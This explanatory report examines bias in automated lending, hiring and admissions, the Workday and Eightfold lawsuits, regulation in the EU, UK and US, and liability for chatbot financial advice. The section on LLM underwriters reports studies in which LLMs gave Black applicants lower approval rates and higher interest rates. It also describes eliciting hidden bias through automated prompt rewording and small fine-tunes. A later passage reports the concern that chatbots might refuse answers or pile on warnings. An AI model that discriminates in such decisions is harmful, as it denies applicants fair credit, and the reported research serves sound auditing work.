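Lenders used statistical scores long before machine learning. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage data to compare traditional models of default with machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. According to FinRegLab's summary of the paper, more accurate predictions would probably increase approvals in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

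A machine-learning model could widen gaps by combining permitted facts in ways that reveal a borrower's race, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. It could also widen them through flexibility, by finding more complicated links between those facts and default. For example, a traditional model might add the same penalty for high debt to every applicant, while a flexible one might learn that high debt matters most for people with unstable incomes. If that combination is more common in one group, that group's average interest rate will rise even if the model can't infer who belongs to it. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gaps mainly to flexibility.

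*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found a similar pattern in actual lending. Automated underwriting, in which software assesses the application, was associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in their cost. Automation may not have caused these differences, because lenders that automate may differ from others in ways that also affect the gaps.

### Why removing race does not remove its influence

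A model that does not use an applicant's race can still produce different results by race, because income, wealth and credit history differ between groups. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that government underwriting software approved minority applicants less often than White applicants, although it did not use race. The minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. Observable risk factors like these explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), which uses data from 2018 and 2019, similar factors explained only about half of the gaps. The rest could be due to discrimination or to risk factors missing from the data.

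Leaving out race can also make a score less accurate for particular groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online lender whose software approved and priced personal loans without human involvement. They could see every input to the lender's model, which outside researchers seldom can. Their main sample was 79,251 loans from 2019.

The test compared how profitable loans to different groups were. If a lender prices risk correctly, the loans should be about equally profitable. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender is overcharging it.

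| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The lender deliberately sought higher returns on riskier loans, but that doesn't explain these gaps. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so they should have been slightly more profitable, but they were less profitable.

The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same data. When the model didn't use race or gender, it underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. A woman and a man with the same financial record would get the same score, even if women with that record default less often. Adding race and gender corrected the errors, but US lending law doesn't allow lenders to use them. Removing gender prevented the lender from treating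 women differently on purpose, but it also made them pay more than their risk justified.

The result for Black borrowers applies only to people who got a loan from this lender, so it doesn't show how the model treated applicants it rejected. Coots and colleagues also had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which puts some borrowers in the wrong group.

### LLMs as loan underwriters

An LLM can read a borrower's name, address and written explanations, which gives it more ways to infer race than a conventional credit model has. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), the researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications and changed the applicant's race and credit score. They asked eight leading models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

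| What the prompt contained | Approval rate for Black applicants | Interest rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| A name that suggests race | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| Race, and an instruction to "use no bias" | No clear difference | 0.14 points higher |

When the prompt stated an applicant's race, being Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as having a credit score 120 points lower. The gaps were largest for applicants with weak credit. When Bowen and colleagues gave the model a city instead of a name, it suggested rates 0.06 points higher for the city with the highest share of Black residents in each state than for the city with the lowest. All eight models suggested higher rates when the prompt described the applicant as Black.

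In a separate sample of approved loans, GPT-4 Turbo suggested substantially higher interest rates for Black borrowers when the prompt included race, although they were no more likely to fall behind on payments. When the prompt omitted race, the suggested rates showed no racial gap after adjustment for credit risk.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found racial gaps in five open models from mid-2024. They doubt that an instruction is an adequate remedy, because it may mask a bias that remains inside the model. They instead adjusted the model's internal activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring, and reduced the gaps by a third on average. In their simplest test, a small Mistral model gave Black applicants with low credit scores higher interest rates but was also more confident about approving them.

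Later tests found no clear gap in decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Approval rates and the model's confidence were the same for Black and White names, and the main results held for a Llama and a Qwen model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no significant gap in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For lending, their results rule out all but small gaps when models rate applicants one at a time, but are less conclusive when models rank them against each other.

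The 8.5-point gap came from prompts that stated the applicant's race. The later tests used only names, so they don't show that this gap has disappeared. Their results should be compared with the 1.3-point gap for names, which means the improvement may be much smaller than it looks. A new test with race stated would show how much the models have changed.

Tripathy and Buckmann also found that Gemma 3 still represented Black and White applicants differently inside the model. When they amplified that difference by a factor of 5 to 40 and added it back at certain layers, almost all the affected decisions reversed. Such amplification wouldn't happen in ordinary use, so this isn't evidence that the model discriminates now. The more practical risk is that someone could bring the bias out. Another LLM did so by repeatedly rewording the prompt, without a request for biased decisions. Fine-tuning fewer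 than 6,000 parameters, added to a single layer, had a similar effect. A bank that changes its prompt or fine-tunes its model should therefore repeat its tests.

### What lenders and colleges use

These experiments show a possible risk more than they describe current lending. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that banks don't normally let an LLM decide on loans, and Tripathy and Buckmann report that LLMs usually predict default from tabular data less well than established models do. Researchers are instead exploring hybrid systems, in which an LLM extracts information from text for a conventional model to use. A bias in the LLM could then affect that model's score without appearing in any decision the LLM makes itself.

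Other kinds of AI are common in finance. Bowen and colleagues cite surveys by the Bank of England and the consulting firm McKinsey in which 75 to 80% of firms used AI. More than 60% planned to adopt it soon for tasks such as fraud detection and credit risk assessment, and half said they only partly understood the AI they used. These figures don't show how many loan decisions depend on AI, since a bank with only a customer service chatbot also counts as a user. For mortgages, FHLBank San Francisco (2023) found that AI was used in marketing, underwriting, property valuation and fraud detection, mostly by large lenders, online lenders and the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages.

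There is less evidence about college admissions. Virginia Tech began using AI to score application essays in autumn 2025, alongside a human reader. A second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. This check catches large disagreements, but not a bias that the model and the reader share, or one that lowers an applicant's score by only a point or two.

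An admissions score is also harder to check than a dropout score, because a college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Chouldechova suggests that equal selection rates suit admissions better than criminal justice, since a college may want to admit the same share of each group. But a 2023 Supreme Court ruling bars US colleges from using race directly to pursue that aim. A college could at least compare the AI's essay scores with human readers' scores, separately for applicants from richer and poorer schools, to see whether the model marks one group down more than people do.

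## Who is answerable when advice or screening does harm?

An applicant who is rejected because of a biased tool could blame the employer that used it or the company that made it. US discrimination law clearly covers employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, will test whether the law also covers software companies.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin summarised his allegations in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them had rejected him. One job matched work he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55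 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His résumé listed his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his 1995 graduation, so software could have inferred his race and age.

A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that AI rejected it, because an employer can also program a form to turn away anyone who lacks a required licence. The run of rejections is also hard to interpret. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), drawing on Reuters, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and more than 27 million job offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about four in 10,000 people who each sent 100 applications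 would get no offers. But the chances vary widely between people and jobs, and with so many applicants, some qualified people will have long runs of rejections even without discrimination.

Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not apply to it because it only sold software, but Judge Lin disagreed in July 2024. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, and other courts had treated an outside company as an agent when an employer handed it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who does the same work. She did not treat every software vendor as an agent, however. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in choosing.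 Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employer's knowledge. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor could not be held liable as the employer's agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

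Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She also held that Workday was not an employment agency, since it screens applicants but doesn't find them. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed. A judge at this stage assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they are plausible, so the ruling does not establish that employers left decisions to Workday's software.

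In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. She reasoned in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that they had all allegedly competed under the same recommendation system. One of Workday's tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday denied that it recommended anyone. Lin replied that software can participate in a decision even if it can't reject an applicant automatically. The hiring experiment in which reviewers followed a moderately biased tool supports her point. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this kind of certification as low, and the certification's only legal effect was to let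 other applicants receive notice of the case.

The age claim depends on a disputed reading of the law. According to HR Dive, Lin ruled in March 2026 that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had ruled the opposite. Law360's timeline *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal in July 2026. A higher court could still reject the age claim, whatever the evidence about the software.

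On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's discrimination law, including over jobs in other states. Workday allegedly designs and runs the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court made an employer's agent directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs can therefore pursue Workday under this law without first proving that a particular customer is liable. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in a work history as signs of illness or disability to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs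 had not followed the procedure for adding it.

### What the court has not decided

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

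Third, Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would be mostly rejections with or without AI. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

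Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to sue individually, and the cost of experts alone would deter most of them.

Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products and that they consider only job qualifications. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its test data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the reason was attorney-client privilege, which covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Privilege encourages companies to test, because they can look for problems without creating evidence against themselves. It also lets a vendor cite its testing in public while applicants have to produce their own evidence from incomplete data.

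### Is an AI score a consumer report?

In a second case, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in a California state court in January 2026, and the case later moved to federal court. According to the complaint, as summarised in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), Eightfold's platform predicts how well applicants would fit a job and can label someone a "team player" or an "introvert" before any person reads the application. The applicants argue that these profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, a claim that does not require them to prove bias.

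The FCRA covers background checks as well as credit files. An employer that orders a report must tell the applicant, get written permission, and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The company that compiled the report must investigate if the applicant disputes its accuracy. If this law applied to AI scores, applicants would find out that a score existed and could correct the facts behind it. Few can do either now, which is partly why there have been so few lawsuits over AI hiring tools.

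The damages could also be very large. The National Law Review gives a range of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. If Eightfold committed one wilful violation against each of a million applicants, it would owe between $100 million and $1 billion.

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Much depends on where its information comes from. Eightfold resembles an employer's in-house tool if it only analyses what an applicant sent to the employer, but looks more like a background-check company if it adds information from elsewhere to a profile. The plaintiffs allege that it draws on multiple sources, while Eightfold says its data comes from candidates and customers.

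TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not courts, should decide whether a law as old as the FCRA covers AI developers. Workday made a similar argument, and Lin rejected it because Congress had already included agents in discrimination law. Courts also regularly apply old definitions to new products, so the FCRA's age is not a good objection. A better one is that this definition may not fit. In October 2026, Mills still described the Eightfold case as a test of that question (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

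### Screening rules in the EU and UK

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance, so applicants do not have to prove harm first. Its list of high-risk uses includes:

- recruitment, including targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates
- assessing creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- deciding who gets into a school, college or course, marking students' work, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests

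The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer or lender that uses the system must tell applicants about it and assign trained people to oversee it. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

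These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them until 2 December 2027. Most tools already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, which gives vendors a reason to release products early and avoid significant design changes afterwards. Since February 2025, however, the EU has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

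EU data protection law already covers some of the gap. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. In 2023, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This resembles Lin's reasoning in the Workday case, although the two courts applied different laws. In a 2025 case from Austria, the EU court held that a customer who was refused a phone contract on credit grounds was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

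UK law now allows solely automated decisions more widely than before, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result and get human intervention. These safeguards don't apply if the employer says that a person made the decision, and many employers had wrongly told the ICO that this was the case. The Equality Act 2010 applies either way. It lets an applicant challenge a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage, and the employer must then justify the rule. But the applicant first needs some sign that the rule exists.

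### State and city rules in the US

The US has no federal law specifically on AI screening, but several states and New York City have their own rules:

| Place | Start date | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 (enforcement) | Yearly independent bias audit of hiring tools, a public summary and notice to candidates |
| California | October 2025 | Discrimination rules apply to automated hiring systems and to vendors acting as agents; employers keep records for four years |
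| Illinois | January 2026 | Ban on AI with discriminatory effects in employment, and notice that the employer uses AI |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Employers can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice, an explanation of adverse decisions, correction of wrong data and human review |

Colorado's law covers lending and education as well as jobs, but it is much weaker than the version passed in 2024. That version required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required users to carry out impact assessments. Companies objected to the cost, and the legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version focuses on what people learn after a decision goes against them. An explanation can help someone correct a wrong debt figure, but it is less likely to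 reveal that a tool rejects one group too often, because each person sees only their own case.

New York City's rule targets that problem directly. An independent auditor calculates selection rates, or the rates of above-average scores, for each sex and racial group, and divides each group's rate by the highest one. The employer must publish the results. But the city doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the rule, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The audits also leave out age and disability, two of the main subjects of the Workday case.

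Compliance appears to be low. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that claims its recruiters make the real decisions can conclude that it needs no audit. The students could not tell these employers from ones that ignored the law.

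In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the rule. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's information line to ask about complaints, three-quarters of their test calls went to the wrong place. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). These could add up to a large sum, but enforcement that relies on complaints will miss many violations because applicants seldom complain about software they have never seen.

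### Federal policy on disparate impact

The federal government has moved away from disparate impact, the legal theory at the centre of the Workday case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The EEOC, which had filed a brief supporting Mobley's case in 2024, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In June 2026, a federal memo argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the 1964 law against job discrimination. The EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines on selection rates follows the same policy.

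Supporters of the change argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers towards racial quotas, because the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to hire in proportion. Defenders of disparate impact reply that employers can keep a test with unequal results if they show that the job requires it. The dispute matters especially for AI because intent is hard to prove. A model can reject one group more often without anyone intending it, and Lin dismissed the intent claim in *Mobley* for lack of evidence of intent. If only intentional discrimination were illegal, most of the unequal outcomes researchers have measured in hiring models would be lawful.

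Applicants and states can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. But they must do it without the help of the EEOC's investigators, who can demand an employer's records before a case reaches court.

The change goes further in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact, and borrowers had relied on a regulation that recognised it. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that removes disparate impact from that regulation. The main regulator of national banks had already stopped examining them for it in 2025. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows them, but that Act doesn't cover people applying for car loans or credit cards. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons for a refusal.

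States can fill part of the gap. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Its model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the claims, but it shows that a regulator with access to a lender's model can find a variable that a borrower with one rejection letter would have had little chance of discovering.

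### Why a licensed adviser has duties that a chatbot does not

In personal advice, nobody screens the user, so most of these rules don't apply. The user's protection depends instead on who gave the advice.

In the UK, a business needs FCA authorisation to advise people on buying or selling particular investments. An authorised adviser must find out about the client's finances, goals, experience and capacity for loss before recommending anything, and the recommendation must suit that client. If it doesn't, the client can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and the ombudsman can order the firm to pay compensation. In the US, a registered investment adviser is a fiduciary and must act in the client's best interest and either avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to consent. Brokers have a somewhat narrower duty when they make recommendations.

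These duties come from the adviser's legal status and the service it offers, so using AI doesn't remove them. The SEC could bring its case over the cash in Schwab's automated portfolios because the service was a registered adviser. A bank is likewise responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google present their chatbots as general tools, not as investment advice services. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred people from using its products for tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved. That rule doesn't stop ChatGPT from answering when someone asks how to invest their savings. In its standard US terms, OpenAI also tells users not to rely on the output as a substitute for professional advice, and limits its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous year.

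Some such answers may fall under the licensing laws. US law exempts publishers of general investment commentary, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same advice. A chatbot that reads a user's linked accounts and recommends selling a particular fund comes much closer to giving personal advice. But a subscription to a general chatbot is not obviously payment for investment advice. Regulators could bring a case to test the boundary, and that case would become stronger as these products become more personal.

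Some of the pension advice in Saturn's test could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. A client who got that advice from an authorised adviser could complain to the ombudsman. Someone who got it from a chatbot would probably have to sue the developer, show that it owed them a duty of care, and explain why they had ignored its warnings. Many of the investors in the FCA's survey wrongly believed that they had the same protection as an adviser's client.

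Other laws cover only parts of the problem. US consumer law bans deceptive marketing, and the Federal Trade Commission used it against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A developer that makes no such promise avoids this kind of case. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will cover software, including AI, and people will not have to prove that the maker was negligent. The rules cover injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as a tax bill caused by bad advice.

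### What regulators have proposed for financial advice

In January 2026, the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, including its effects on consumers and whether regulators would need to adapt. The Mills Review reported in July 2026, and the FCA responded in October. The FCA's powers are limited because legislation determines which activities need its authorisation. It can change the rules for a bank's chatbot, but bringing general-purpose chatbots under the same regime would probably require action by the government.

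The FCA has generally argued that its existing rules can deal with AI. These rules already require firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and they make senior managers personally accountable for their areas. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). It warned that waiting to see what happened exposed consumers to serious harm, and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm is accountable for it. Both positions mainly concern authorised firms, so clearer duties for a bank's managers would not help someone who asked ChatGPT for advice.

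Since April 2026, authorised firms in the UK have been able to provide "targeted support", a service between full advice and none, in which they suggest an option to a group of people with similar circumstances. A bank could tell customers with large cash balances and no expensive debts to consider a particular type of investment fund, without assessing each person's whole situation. The firm must still design the groups carefully, and customers can take complaints to the ombudsman. An AI company could seek authorisation to offer the same service, but it has little reason to while it can answer similar questions without authorisation.

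The SEC's main attempt to regulate investment algorithms dealt with conflicts of interest. In July 2023, it proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests first. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. In experiments, warnings about sponsorship failed to protect people, which supports requiring more than disclosure. Brokers and advisers objected that the definition of technology was so broad that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets, and that existing duties already dealt with conflicts. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

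The objection that the proposal was too broad was fair, since checking every spreadsheet would cost a lot and protect few people. The existing duties are less reassuring, because they let a firm deal with many conflicts by disclosing them. But even the full proposal would have applied only to registered firms, so it would not have stopped the developer of a general-purpose chatbot from favouring a sponsor's fund.

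### Study and career advice

Someone who chooses the wrong degree has no equivalent of the financial ombudsman to turn to. Public schools in the US usually require counsellors to have a state credential, but independent college consultants and career coaches generally need no licence in the US or the UK. A company whose chatbot gives poor career advice therefore isn't avoiding duties that a human coach would have.

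Courts have been reluctant to hold schools liable for poor education, partly because so many things affect how a student's life turns out. They have been more willing to allow claims over false statements of fact. In 2001, Iowa's Supreme Court allowed a former student who had lost a basketball scholarship to sue his school district because a counsellor had allegedly told him, wrongly, that an English course would count towards eligibility for college sport. The court limited the duty to specific information that a student needs and relies on, so it wouldn't cover general advice about which career to choose.

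An organisation can be liable for false statements by its own chatbot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a college could be answerable if its chatbot gave a false financial aid deadline, although a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind courts elsewhere. The reasoning applies less well when a student gets the wrong deadline from ChatGPT, because OpenAI was not describing its own service.

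The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers some tools that schools use, including systems that assess what level of education a student should receive. A counsellor's software could fall into that category, but a general-purpose chatbot that a student asks about where to apply probably would not, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose.

Discrimination law is also a poor fit for career advice. Title VII covers employers, unions and employment agencies. A service that matches people with vacancies might count as an agency. Workday did not, because it only screened people who had already applied. But a chatbot that advises a woman to ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to a man does not employ her or find her a job. Even if another law applied, she would see only her own answer and have no reason to suspect that a man had received a higher figure.

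### Would new duties for chatbots help users?

Opponents of new duties worry that if every answer about savings had to meet an adviser's standard, developers might refuse to answer or add so many warnings that the answers became useless. Wealthy people could still pay an adviser, but most people would have to manage without one. The lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, in which AI advice generally raised savings, gives this argument some support. Without new duties, existing law on fraud, deceptive marketing and negligence would still apply.

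Those who favour new duties reply that these laws seldom help in practice. A user who loses £2,000 because a chatbot gave an outdated tax rate won't hire a lawyer to establish a new duty of care. The developer therefore pays for almost none of the chatbot's errors and has less reason to prevent them. Licensed advisers also complain of unfair competition, because they pay for insurance, compliance and compensation while chatbots answer the same questions without those costs. Advisers would profit from stricter rules for chatbots, but that doesn't make the point about redress wrong.

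The two sides disagree mainly about how developers would respond to a duty. Nobody has tested whether a modest one would make them withdraw financial answers or improve them, and the result probably depends on what the duty requires. Full suitability checks for every question about a household budget would be expensive and would prevent little harm. A narrower rule could apply only when a chatbot recommends a specific product or its developer takes money from a company that sells one. The developer would have to record the recommendation, disclose any payment, ensure that the payment did not influence the answer, and offer a free way to complain.

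Such a rule would leave most general guidance alone, but it would also fail to cover some costly mistakes. Advice on when to withdraw a pension can lead to a large tax bill even if it doesn't name a product. Legislators could list a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as transferring a pension, and require a chatbot advising on them to ask for missing facts or refer the user to a qualified adviser. In the UK, people with a defined benefit pension worth more than £30,000 must already take regulated advice before they give up its guaranteed income, so a chatbot's answer can't be the only advice they receive.
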